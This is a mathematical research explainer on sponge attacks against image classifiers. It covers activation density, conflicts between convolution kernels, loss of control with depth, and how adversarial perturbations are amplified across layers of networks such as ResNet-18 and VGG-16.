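For an opposite pair, $w$ and $-w$, the multipliers in the impossibility rule are both 1, so the units conflict exactly when their thresholds add up to zero or more. If both thresholds are zero, every input leaves at least one unit inactive. If both are −0.2, any input with $w \cdot x$ between −0.2 and 0.2 activates both units.

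Real pairs are only approximately opposite, so they can still be linearly independent. A patch that activates both then exists for any thresholds, but it may have to be very large. If two kernels of unit length have dot product $\rho$, a patch of unit length that excites them equally gives each a response of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

A patch of length 1 can produce an equal response of at most 0.71 from two perpendicular kernels of length 1. This limit falls to 0.22 when the kernels' cosine similarity $\rho$ is −0.9, and to 0.07 when it is −0.99. At $\rho = -0.99$, the patch needs a length of 14 to produce a response of 1 from both kernels. So even where the 147 values of a 7×7 patch guarantee a solution for 64 trained kernels, nearly opposite kernels with positive thresholds can push that solution outside the pixel range. How often this happens in ResNet-18 is uncertain, since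 Shang and colleagues measured such pairs in AlexNet.

### From one patch to a whole image

An attacker has to account for every patch of an image, and neighbouring patches share pixels. In ResNet-18's first layer, the 7×7 kernels move two pixels at a time, so adjacent patches share five of their seven columns. Each extra patch adds 64 inequalities but only a few new pixel values.

| Block of kernel positions | Inequalities | Pixel values involved | Inequalities per value |
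|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 64 | 147 | 0.44 |
| 2 × 2 | 256 | 243 | 1.05 |
| 3 × 3 | 576 | 363 | 1.59 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,024 | 507 | 2.02 |
| whole image (112 × 112) | 802,816 | 150,528 | 5.33 |

Linear independence no longer holds by the second row. By the fourth row, the ratio exceeds 2, the value at which a random system has a 50% chance of having a solution.

For large random systems, this threshold is extremely sharp. *Random cones in high dimensions I* (2020) traces the study of such thresholds to 1970s work on linear programming, where they separate solvable from unsolvable problems. With 150,528 unknowns, the chance of a solution is 50% at 301,056 inequalities, and by Orhan's bell-curve approximation, about 700 more would cut it to 10%. At 802,816 inequalities, the coin-toss version of Wendel's theorem makes a solution as likely as a result at least 560 standard deviations below the average.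 If the inequalities were random, almost certainly no image would activate the whole layer.

But Cover's count assumes general position, which Orhan defines as any $n$ or fewer of the points being linearly independent. The 2 × 2 block doesn't meet this condition because its 256 responses depend on only 243 values. Unlike a random system, a convolutional layer also repeats the same 64 kernels and thresholds at every position, which makes the problem much smaller.

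Suppose an image activates every unit. If we ignore the borders, a copy shifted by two pixels does too, because the kernels move two pixels at a time and the shift moves each response to the neighbouring position. The average of all such shifted copies also activates every unit, since each of its responses is an average of numbers above the same threshold. This averaged image repeats every two pixels in both directions, so it has only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 free values. An image that activates the whole layer therefore exists only if 12 numbers can satisfy 64 inequalities.

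The ratio is 5.33 again, but the numbers are now small enough for an exact calculation. With random kernels and zero thresholds, Wendel's theorem gives a chance of about one in 12 million. That is far higher than the 560 standard deviations suggested, but still too low to help an attacker. Both figures come from the layer's shape rather than from measurements on ResNet-18, whose kernels are trained and whose thresholds are mostly negative.

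The averaging argument covers only units that are active at every position, so it doesn't limit images that activate most units but leave different ones inactive at different positions. If all 802,816 inequalities were independent and random, adding up the kernels would activate $\Phi(\sqrt{1/5.33})$, or about 67% of the units, and some other images would activate more. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) analyses the smallest number of active units that any input can produce in a very large random layer. Reversing the sign of the input swaps active and inactive units, so this is also the smallest number of units an attacker must leave inactive.

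That work concerns how wide a layer must be for its output to determine its input. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, had linked this question to the spherical perceptron, a model from statistical physics. At the critical width, even the input that activates the fewest units activates as many units as there are input values. The input that activates the most units leaves that same number inactive, so if the layer has $\alpha$ outputs per input value, at most a fraction $1 - 1/\alpha$ of its units can be active. These results assume independent, normally distributed weights, so they are a benchmark and don't describe any trained network.

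### Why a uniform input avoids much of the conflict

The interior patches of a flat image are identical, so neighbouring patches don't conflict and only 64 inequalities remain there, one for each kernel. But the image has only three free values, so there are about 21 inequalities per value. If the thresholds were zero, a flat colour would activate about half of a set of random kernels and would be a worse choice than a repeating pattern with 12 free values.

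The uniform input succeeds because its near-zero responses pass every negative threshold, so the patch doesn't have to resemble any kernel. A patch can even pass the thresholds of two opposite kernels if both thresholds are negative. The impossibility rule doesn't apply in that case because the thresholds of the canceling kernels add up to less than zero.

A patch can also contain a small amount of texture and still activate all the units. If all kernels have unit length and all thresholds are at or below $-t$, every patch with a Euclidean norm below $t$ does so, because the size of a response cannot exceed the norm of the patch. On Müller and Quiring's generated images, whose pixels vary with a standard deviation of 2/255, the response of such a kernel varies by only 0.008 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

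A flat input can activate a channel with a positive threshold only if the channel responds strongly enough to the plain colour. Müller and Quiring measured an average density of 0.710 for their generated images on ResNet-18, compared with 0.592 for photographs. The 29% of units that stayed inactive fits this explanation, but that figure is an average over all the ReLU layers, so it does not show how much of the inactivity comes from conflicts between first-layer kernels.

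An attacker could in principle do better than a flat image. For example, two units might have opposite kernels, $w$ with a threshold of −0.2 and $-w$ with a threshold of +0.1. A flat patch with a response of zero activates only the unit for $w$. A faint pattern with $w \cdot x = -0.15$ activates both, because −0.15 is above −0.2 and the other unit's response of 0.15 is above 0.1. To gain in this way, the attacker must tune the pattern to specific thresholds. Müller and Quiring similarly conclude from their experiments that future attacks must optimise activations more precisely than by just maximising them.

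### The cost of matching every kernel

Positive thresholds are where matching becomes necessary, and it has a price. Suppose the $K$ kernels are orthonormal, meaning that each has unit length and any two are perpendicular. For any patch of unit length, the squared responses then add up to at most 1:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (w_k \cdot x)^2 \le \|x\|^2 = 1$$

If all $K$ responses are equal, each can be at most $1/\sqrt{K}$, and the patch $x = (w_1 + \dots + w_K)/\sqrt{K}$ reaches this limit. With 64 kernels, the limit is 0.125. A patch that matches only one kernel gets a response of 1 from that kernel and 0 from the others.

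The same inequality limits how many units can pass a positive threshold. If every threshold is $t$, a patch of unit length can activate fewer than $1/t^2$ units. With $t = 0.2$, it can activate at most 24 of the 64 kernels, and a patch would need a length above 1.6 to activate all 64.

The limit is tighter for small perturbations. Under a maximum-norm budget of 0.03, the Euclidean norm of the change to a 147-value patch is at most $0.03\sqrt{147}$, or 0.36. An attacker who raises all 64 responses by the same amount can raise each by at most 0.045.

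Real kernels are not orthonormal, which can help or hurt. If every pair of unit-length kernels has the same dot product $\rho$, the best equal response becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

For 64 kernels, a slight similarity between them ($\rho = 0.1$) raises the best match one input can have with all of them at once from 0.125 to 0.34, and a slight opposition ($\rho = -0.01$) lowers it to 0.08. At $\rho = -1/63$ the best match is zero because the kernels sum to zero, as the three kernels did in the two-value example.

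### Maximising the total response instead

Some attacks avoid the conflict between kernels because they maximise the overall change in a layer and don't need every unit to rise. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation that would change the labels of many different images. For a small perturbation $v$ of an image $x$, the change in a layer's output is approximately $J(x)v$. Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the sensitivity of every output of the layer to every pixel value. They chose the perturbation that makes this change as large as possible over a batch of images:

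$$\max_{v} \sum_{j} \|J(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_p = L$$

Here $L$ is the size of the perturbation in the $p$-norm, and the $q$-norm measures the change in the layer. The solution is a $(p,q)$-singular vector of the matrix that stacks the Jacobians of all the images. Khrulkov and Oseledets used the maximum norm ($p = \infty$) for the perturbation and $q = 10$ for most of their experiments.

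For 64 images and the first pooling layer of the classifier VGG-19, storing the stacked matrix would take roughly 30 terabytes. They used a power method instead, which needs only products with the matrix. Starting from any $v$ of maximum norm 1, it repeats

$$v \leftarrow \mathrm{sgn}\big(J^\top \psi(Jv)\big), \qquad \psi(y) = \mathrm{sgn}(y)\,|y|^{q-1}$$

Each step computes the changes in the layer's outputs, raises them to the power $q-1$ so that the largest changes count most, maps the result back to the pixels, and keeps only the sign of each entry. After the last step, the attacker multiplies $v$ by $L$.

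The best perturbations built from 64 images, with a maximum change of 10 out of 255 brightness levels, changed the predicted label for 60% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. With only 16 images, the figure for VGG-19 still reached 56%. A larger response in the attacked layer did not always change more labels. The perturbation that reached 60% had a singular value of 785, while one built for a later layer had a singular value of 3,064 and reached 52%.

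The choice of $q$ determines whether the attack favours a few large responses or many small ones. The earlier example of 64 orthonormal kernels with zero thresholds and a unit-length patch illustrates this.

| Quantity | Patch matches one kernel | Patch matches all 64 equally |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of responses ($q = 1$) | 1 | 8 |
| Euclidean norm ($q = 2$) | 1 | 1 |
| Norm with $q = 10$ | 1 | 0.19 |
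| Largest response ($q = \infty$) | 1 | 0.125 |
| Active units | 1 | 64 |

With $q = 10$, the objective is much higher for the patch that activates a single unit. When Khrulkov and Oseledets varied $q$ on VGG-19, larger values gave clearer edge-like patterns, and the share of changed labels peaked at about 63% near $q = 5$. This fits the idea that concentrated changes are more likely to alter a label, but the experiment counted changed labels and not active units, so the link to their density is derived from the objective.

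The objective also counts increases and decreases in a unit's response equally. A perturbation along $w$ raises the response of kernel $w$ and lowers that of its opposite, $-w$, by the same amount, and both changes add to the total. Opposite pairs are therefore no obstacle to this method, though they are the worst case for an attacker who wants every unit active. If the attacked layer comes after a ReLU, the Jacobian has a row of zeros for each unit whose pre-activation is negative, so switching on an inactive unit adds nothing to the objective.

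## Why does an input lose control over activation density in deeper layers?

Müller and Quiring write that an input has less impact on deeper layers, which makes it difficult to control activation distributions there through the image alone. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues made a similar observation in *Sponge Examples* (2020), which introduced these attacks, and Müller and Quiring say they confirmed it empirically. The claim is plausible, but neither paper gives the density of each layer, and several effects could explain it.

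### What the attack papers measured

Shumailov and colleagues write only one sentence about depth, stating that more of the effect on density comes in the first few layers. Müller and Quiring plot channel statistics for the first ten BN-ReLU sequences of ResNet-18, chosen because the effect mainly occurs early. ResNet-18 has 17 ReLUs, so the plot omits the last seven, which are needed to test the claim.

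The claim that most of the effect comes early is also ambiguous, because it could be true even if the input lost no control with depth. Feature maps shrink with depth, so the first ten ReLUs produce about 2.06 million of the network's 2.31 million activations, or 89%. If an image raised density by ten percentage points in every layer, 89% of the extra active units would still come from the first ten ReLUs.

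Comparing networks of different depths is an indirect test. If attacks lose control over activation density with depth, their density gains should be smaller in the deeper networks of a family. The table shows these gains over photographs in percentage points, based on Müller and Quiring's average densities. The number in each network's name is its number of layers.

| Network | Density on photographs | Gain, uniform images | Gain, gradient-based search | Gain, genetic algorithm |
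|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.2% | 11.8 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.7% | 8.3 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 50.6% | 7.4 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 51.1% | 6.7 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39.7% | 6.5 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| DenseNet-201 | 47.8% | 5.2 | 7.8 | 7.3 |

Uniform images raise activation density less in deeper ResNets and DenseNets. The genetic algorithm raises it by about the same amount at every depth, while the gradient-based search gets weaker with depth in the ResNets but stronger in the DenseNets. In Shumailov and colleagues' original experiments, the genetic algorithm's gains were much smaller, at most 3.2 points, but they also didn't decline steadily with depth. These networks differ in more than depth, so the comparison is only suggestive. It supports the claim that inputs lose control with depth better for uniform images than for images that a search has tuned to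 the network.

Permanently inactive units don't explain the limit either, at least in the ResNets. Shumailov and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and highest possible value for every unit across the full range of pixel values. If both are zero, no image can activate the unit. By this test, up to 98.1% of units in ResNet-18, 99.8% in ResNet-50 and 81.1% in DenseNet-161 could have non-zero values. However, the method treats each unit separately, so these percentages don't show that one image can activate all those units together.

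Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) reported larger effects in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*. They attacked four networks trained on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while keeping the predicted labels unchanged. Average activation sparsity fell by a factor of 1.16 to 1.52 when the size of the perturbation was limited, and by 1.55 to 1.82 when any valid image was allowed. These figures also cover whole networks. The only layer they plotted separately is the first convolutional layer of a CIFAR-10 network, where the attack raised the values of negative pre-activations but kept them small.

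The reported timings roughly indicate how deep the change went. On VGG-16, sparsity started at 45–50% and fell by a factor of 1.79, and a simulated accelerator that skips zeros took about 1.4 times as long to run. The first four ReLUs produce 71% of the network's activations, but the layers they feed perform only 36% of its multiplications. If the attack had changed only those four ReLUs, their density would have had to rise by about 30 percentage points to explain the lost sparsity, which would have added only about 20% more work. The simulated slowdown was about 40%, so the attack probably changed deeper layers too. This estimate assumes that every layer started with the same density, that the reported average counts all units equally, and that running time is proportional to the number of non-zero inputs.

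The original VGG-16 has no batch normalisation, so this result does not directly contradict what Müller and Quiring say about their networks. But it makes a general rule about depth less convincing.

### Why deeper layers are harder to reach

An attacker can only set a deep layer to values that the earlier weights produce from some image. This already removes options in the second layer. In the first layer, if thresholds are zero and pixel values are centred on zero, negating a patch that leaves a unit inactive activates it. The second layer receives ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so a kernel with weights of −1 and −2 on two channels and a threshold of zero is inactive for every image. The attacker also has to control all of ResNet-18's units with the same 150,528 pixel values, about 15 units per value.

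Each deep unit also sums many channels. In the last stage of ResNet-18, a 3×3 kernel spans 512 channels and adds up 4,608 products. Split each activation into its average over ordinary images, $m_i$, and the deviation $d_i(x)$ that a particular image $x$ causes:

$$z(x) = \sum_i w_i m_i + \sum_i w_i d_i(x)$$

The first sum is the same for every image. In the second sum, unrelated deviations partly cancel, so the total of $N$ deviations grows like $\sqrt{N}$. If the weights have a non-zero average, the first sum grows like $N$ and dominates in a wide layer. Summing also hides detail, because a sum of many unrelated terms tends towards a bell curve whatever the distribution of each term. An attacker who shapes the distribution in one layer may therefore pass on little more than its mean and spread. This argument is weaker for trained kernels, because training produces weights that match meaningful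 deviations, which then add up instead of cancelling.

The stored constants of batch normalisation then determine which of these sums are positive. If an image gives a channel outputs that follow a bell curve with mean $\mu'$ and standard deviation $\sigma'$, the channel's density is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu'-\theta_c}{\sigma'}\right)$$

For an image whose mean and spread match the stored values, the density is $\Phi(\beta_c/\gamma_c)$. The example channel from earlier, with a scale of 1 and a shift of −0.3, therefore has a density of 38%. To raise it to 60% without changing the spread, the attacker has to move the channel's mean up by 0.55 standard deviations. A deep layer has hundreds of channels, and the attacker has to move most of them in the right direction with one image.

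In networks without batch normalisation, the biases play a similar role. Ordinary images seem to differ little in overall density. Krithivasan and colleagues found that sparsity varied by only about 6% across 500 images in one of their CIFAR-10 networks. An attacker who can influence training is not bound by this limit. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) manipulated training so that the finished network used more energy on test images in general, without having to craft each image.

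Pooling raises density for every input and reduces the differences between inputs. If the four units in a pooling window were independent, pooling would raise a map with 50% density to 94% and a map with 70% density to 99%, shrinking the difference from 20 points to about 5. Neighbouring units tend to be active together, so the actual effect is smaller.

Residual connections also raise density for every input. Suppose the layers inside a block produce values on a bell curve around zero, so that half would pass the ReLU. An independent skip connection then adds values that come from a ReLU applied to the same bell curve. Half of the added values are zero and leave the chance of passing at 50%, while the other half raise it to 75%. The density becomes 62.5% for any image, which leaves less room for an attack. But the connection also carries early activations forward unchanged, so it preserves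 some of the image's influence.

### Wide random networks

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied fully connected networks with random weights and very wide layers, a simpler case that allows exact calculations. Each pre-activation is a sum of many independent random terms, so for a given image, the pre-activations in a wide layer follow a bell curve centred on zero. A ReLU passes only the positive half, so about half the units are active in every layer, whatever the image. In a layer of 1,000 units, this share varies by chance by about 1.6 percentage points.

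This alone cannot explain a loss of control with depth, because density is equally fixed in the first layer. The effect of depth appears when two images go through the same network. Poole and colleagues derive a general formula for how the correlation between their pre-activations changes from one layer to the next. For ReLU networks without biases, it becomes

$$c_{\ell+1} = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-c_\ell^2} + c_\ell\,(\pi - \arccos c_\ell)\right)$$

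Here $c_\ell$ is the correlation in layer $\ell$, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of pre-activations. For two orthogonal images, whose pixel values have a dot product of zero, $c_1 = 0$. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also starts its version of the calculation at $c_1 = 0$.

The correlation appears in the first step because activations are never negative, so even unrelated images produce lists of activations that point in partly the same direction. If the pre-activations have a standard deviation of 1, the activations have a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and a mean square of 1/2. For two unrelated images, the average product of their activations is the square of the mean, $1/(2\pi)$. Dividing this by the mean square gives a correlation of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32.

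| Layer | Correlation | Angle | Units active for only one of the two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 71° | 40% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 60° | 34% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 53° | 29% |
| 6 | 0.74 | 43° | 24% |
| 11 | 0.87 | 29° | 16% |
| 21 | 0.95 | 18° | 10% |

The last column is the angle divided by 180°. By layer 21, two unrelated images put 90% of the units in the same state, so their densities can differ by at most 10 percentage points and usually differ by much less. In layers of 1,000 units, the typical difference in density falls from 2.2 points in the first layer to 1.0 in layer 21. Switching to an unrelated image therefore changes density less in deeper layers, but a small perturbation of a single image can still grow with depth.

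How fast the images converge depends on the weights and biases. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that the correlation usually approaches its final value $c^*$ exponentially:

$$|c_\ell - c^*| \sim e^{-\ell/\xi_c}$$

The depth scale $\xi_c$ is the number of layers over which the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. If $c^*$ is 1, then $\xi_c = -1/\ln\chi_1$, where $\chi_1$ is the slope of the correlation map at 1. For a ReLU network, $\chi_1$ is half of $\sigma_w^2$, the weight variance times the number of inputs to a unit. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1.5$ and random biases, the depth scale is about 3.5 layers. The biases speed up convergence because they add the same numbers for every image. With $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, the slope is 1 and the depth scale is infinite. The images still converge in that case, but more slowly than exponentially.

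Networks with other activation functions can lose different information at different depths. With tanh, an S-shaped function that keeps activations between −1 and 1, Poole and colleagues found that the overall size of the pre-activations often settled within 4 layers, while correlations between different inputs took about 20. An attacker's influence on size would therefore disappear well before the differences between images do. A ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases instead preserves size indefinitely, and doubling an image's contrast doubles every activation without switching any unit on or off.

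These results describe an image chosen without knowledge of the weights, so they model a blind attacker better than a white-box one. The bell curve requires each layer's weights to be independent of the activations entering it, and a white-box attacker looks for an image that breaks this independence. For example, summing the first-layer kernels gives a patch that activates well over half of a random layer.

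### What training and batch normalisation change

A trained network cannot lose all the differences between images, or it would give every image the same label. Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks of varying depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that training worked only when the depth was not much larger than $\xi_c$. Trainable networks must therefore start with weights that let differences through. These weights preserve differences in the activation pattern, which determines the label, but they don't give an attacker control over density, because many different patterns have the same share of active units.

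Batch normalisation also counteracts the convergence in the table. The activations' positive average adds a constant to each channel's convolution output, and batch normalisation removes it by subtracting the channel's mean. In the random model, this brings the correlation between two unrelated images from 0.32 back to zero. This fits the earlier finding in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that, without batch normalisation, deep units in a plain untrained network stopped switching between inputs. All seven of Müller and Quiring's classifiers use batch normalisation, so the shrinking angle is a weak explanation for what they saw.

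However, a trained network subtracts a stored mean, which suits images that resemble the training data but not images of random noise. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that their networks always put noise images in the same class. These images also produced low activation density, and when the genetic algorithm added noise to every pixel of an image that produced dense activations, density fell back to the level of pure noise. Restricting the noise to 1% of the pixels prevented this. All the noise images have nearly the same overall statistics, and these networks average each channel over the whole image before the final layer. This would make the images look alike anyway, so their shared class need not mean that unrelated images converge.

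The usual activation density for a type of image can also change with the training data, even when the architecture stays the same. In Müller and Quiring's experiment, fine-tuning on 2,510 uniform photographs raised sparsity on 216 others by 4.5% on average, while fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen photographs brought no gain. The experiment was small and its results aren't broken down by layer, so the change may have happened mostly in early layers.

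Density also varies with the subject of a photograph. On ResNet-18, Shumailov and colleagues found the highest densities for greenhouses and howler monkeys and the lowest for wings and spotlights, and the same classes tended to be dense in related architectures. Deeper layers, which respond to more complex content, may contribute to these differences, but textures typical of each class could also produce them in the first few layers. The ranking is a little surprising if uniformity is the main cause of density, since photographs of wings and spotlights often have plain backgrounds.

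### How long a flat image stays flat

Müller and Quiring also say that narrow distributions mostly stay narrow throughout the forward pass, so the uniform-input effect recurs in later BN-ReLU sequences. A distribution could stay narrow while the attacker loses control over where it lies, which would reconcile this with their statement that the input's impact decreases with depth. A narrow distribution switches a whole channel on if it lies just above the zero threshold and off if it lies just below.

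A flat mid-grey image gives every first-layer kernel an output of zero away from the border. The activations there depend only on the stored constants, and each later layer transforms them with its own weights and constants, so the attacker cannot adjust the resulting density. Müller and Quiring's finding that the mean brightness of a uniform image barely affects density fits this account. In the first ten sequences of ResNet-18, the channel means for sponge examples stay close to zero, where most thresholds make activation more likely. If the means spread out in later layers, narrow distributions would no longer help the attacker.

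Activations also become less flat with depth, because convolutional layers pad the border with zeros and each layer spreads the effect of this padding further inwards. For ResNet-18, the layer sizes determine how many positions the padding cannot affect.

| Part of ResNet-18 | ReLUs | Width of the map | Positions the border cannot affect, at the last ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 112 | 95% |
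| Stage 1 | 2–5 | 56 | 65% |
| Stage 2 | 6–9 | 28 | 29% |
| Stage 3 | 10–13 | 14 | 0.5% |
| Stage 4 | 14–17 | 7 | 0% |

In the last stage, the border can affect every position, so even a uniform image no longer guarantees the same value across a channel. The effect may be small near the centre, where only a few of the many paths come from the border. At the tenth BN-ReLU sequence, where Müller and Quiring's plot ends, the border still cannot affect 25% of positions, so the plot cannot show whether distributions stay narrow once it can affect all of them. Measuring the spread, mean and density of every channel at all 17 ReLUs, for uniform images and for photographs, would show whether the width or the position of the distributions changes first.

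## Why can a small perturbation still grow with depth?

An attacker who can barely change a deep layer's activation density may still change its activations a lot. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes small perturbations as "progressively amplified" by deep networks. Similarly, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that limiting the perturbation to 16 brightness levels per pixel does not limit the changes inside ResNet-50, and that adversarial images activate parts of feature maps that the original images leave inactive. In *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome* (2018), the distance between the feature maps of original and adversarial images grew with depth for every attack tested.

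A perturbation can grow with depth even as control over density fades, because density is an average over all the units in a layer. Suppose a layer has 10,000 pre-activations drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a perturbation raises or lowers each by 0.5 at random. The vector of pre-activations has a Euclidean norm of about 100, and the change has a norm of 50, about half as large. About 960 units switch on and about 960 switch off. These switches nearly cancel, so the density typically moves by less than half a percentage point.

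The same change can have a large effect on one unit in the next layer. Suppose that unit has 10,000 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01, and its output on ordinary images has a standard deviation of 1. If the signs of the changes match the signs of the weights, the output shifts by 50 standard deviations. The attacker has moved the layer along one sensitive direction, which hardly affects an average over the layer.

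### Relative difference and amplification

If $a_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ for the original image and $a_\ell(x')$ the list for the perturbed one, their relative difference is

$$R_\ell = \frac{\|a_\ell(x') - a_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|a_\ell(x)\|_2}$$

The relative difference $R_\ell$ is divided by the size of the original activations because layers differ in scale. The amplification $g_\ell = R_{\ell+1}/R_\ell$ is the factor by which this difference changes from one layer to the next. These factors multiply, so a small amplification in each layer can produce a large difference after many layers. For example, a relative difference of 1% that is amplified by 1.3 in each of 15 layers grows to about 51%, since $1.3^{15} \approx 51$. At 1.1 per layer it would grow only about fourfold, and at 0.9 it would shrink to about a fifth of its original value.

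The usual limit on such growth is the Lipschitz constant. For a layer $F$, it is the smallest number $\psi$ with

$$\|F(u) - F(v)\| \le \psi\,\|u - v\| \quad \text{for all inputs } u, v$$

A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, since setting negative numbers to zero never moves two numbers further apart. Batch normalisation multiplies differences in channel $c$ by $|\gamma_c|/\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon_0}$, which is large when the channel's stored variance is small. A convolution's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on how much the whole stack can stretch a difference.

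*Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) notes that the layers' Lipschitz constants exceed 1 in practice, so a small change in the input may produce a large change in the last layers. But a constant above 1 makes growth possible, not certain. Suppose one layer doubles its first value and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound on their combined growth is 4, yet together they return every input unchanged.

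In random networks, the average gain, the worst-case gain and the bound can differ greatly. In very wide ReLU layers of equal width, with no biases and weights scaled to preserve the size of the activations, a small random perturbation keeps the same relative size on average, because the earlier correlation map has a slope of 1 for nearly identical inputs. A single layer stretches a perturbation in its most sensitive direction by a factor of 2.4. Multiplying this factor across 15 layers gives a bound of more than 500,000, but random-matrix theory puts the largest gain of the whole stack at only about 9. The gain is much smaller than the bound because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most.

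Attacks search for directions with a large gain, so their perturbations should grow faster than noise. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework* (Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani, 2022) reports higher relative differences for adversarial perturbations than for several types of random noise in four networks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) gave much higher values than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. The experiments used default noise settings and did not match the noise's size to the attacks, so the comparison is rough.

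The size of a perturbation also doesn't reliably predict its effect when comparing attacks. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, tested Inception-ResNet V2, a large image classifier, on images from Tiny ImageNet. One attack's perturbations had a mean squared error of 1.07 and reduced accuracy from 82% to 59%. Another attack's perturbations were slightly larger, with a mean squared error of 1.26, but reduced accuracy only to 76%.

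### How fast the difference grows in a real network

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, measured the relative difference after every activation function of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They used 1,000 images and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The average relative difference rose from 0.01 after the first activation function to 0.65 after the fifteenth. This is 65-fold growth over 14 steps, or a factor of about 1.35 per step, close to the 1.3 in the example. Because the starting value is rounded to two decimals, the true factor per step could be between 1.31 and 1.42.

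The growth was far from even:

| Activation functions in VGG-16 | Relative difference | Growth | Average amplification per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 12-fold | 1.86 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.12 to 0.51 | 4.3-fold | 1.34 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.51 to 0.65 | 1.3-fold | 1.05 |

Ding and colleagues describe the growth as slow in the first and last layers and fastest in the middle. That is true of the absolute increase in $R$, but the ratios are highest at the start. In the later layers the difference sometimes fell, from 0.53 to 0.48 at the twelfth activation function and from 0.53 to 0.52 at the fourteenth. Growth was also uneven in their AlexNet, where the difference stayed at 0.17 from the fourth activation function to the fifth, then jumped to 0.43 at the sixth.

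This growth must eventually slow. ReLU activations are never negative, so two lists of activations with equal norm can have a relative difference of at most $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which they reach when no unit is active in both. If the difference in the 1.3-per-layer example kept growing at the same rate, it would pass that limit after four more layers. Low amplification late in a network can therefore mean that the attack has already changed most of what it can.

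The 65-fold growth is also much larger than the 9-fold growth for random layers. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because VGG-16 is convolutional and its layers differ in width. Still, the gap suggests that training either raises the gain of individual layers or aligns their sensitive directions. This is plausible because a trained network has to carry the differences between classes to its output.

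### Are there a few large jumps?

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) propose that adversarial perturbations grow mainly at a few places in the network. They compared pairs of original and altered images using four models (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13) on each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). Some of the altered images came from four attacks, and the others from harmless changes (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise).

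Their measure of amplification differs from $g_\ell$. If $z_k$ is the output of stage $k$ and $n_k$ the number of values in it, they define

$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x')-z_k(x)\|_2^2}{n_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k+\varepsilon_A}$$

with $\varepsilon_A = 10^{-4}$ to avoid division by zero. The differences are squared and absolute. A layer that simply doubles every value has $g = 1$ but $A_k$ close to 4.

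For each transition between stages, Yun and colleagues set a bound three standard deviations above the mean of $A_k$ over the harmless changes. At least one transition exceeded its bound in 87.5% of the attack pairs, compared with 3.6% of the harmless pairs. The rate was 99.9% for PGD, 94% for FGSM, 80% for AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks) and 76% for Carlini–Wagner. Because each bound comes from the same transition in the same network, differences in scale between layers do not explain this result.

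The choice of harmless changes could explain part of it. A flipped photograph differs from the original in most of its pixels, so the difference starts large and has little room to grow, while an adversarial perturbation starts small. Random noise is a fairer comparison. In a related test, Yun and colleagues combined the largest $A_k$ with a score based on the network's output, and set a threshold that only 5% of noisy images should exceed. The test still flagged about 80% of the attack pairs, compared with 96% when they set the threshold using crops. Attacks therefore seem to grow more than noise, though by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

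The evidence for concentration is harder to interpret. On average, the largest $A_k$ made up 70% of the sum of all the $A_k$ for an attack pair, compared with 12.5% if all eight transitions had equal values. But amplifications multiply, so a transition's share of the sum is a poor measure of how much it contributed to the total growth. If one transition has $A_k = 10$, another has 0.1 and six have 1, the largest accounts for 62% of the sum, although the difference ends at its original size. A 70% share also does not require a dramatic jump. If the other seven values are 1, the largest has to be about 16, which is a fourfold increase before squaring.

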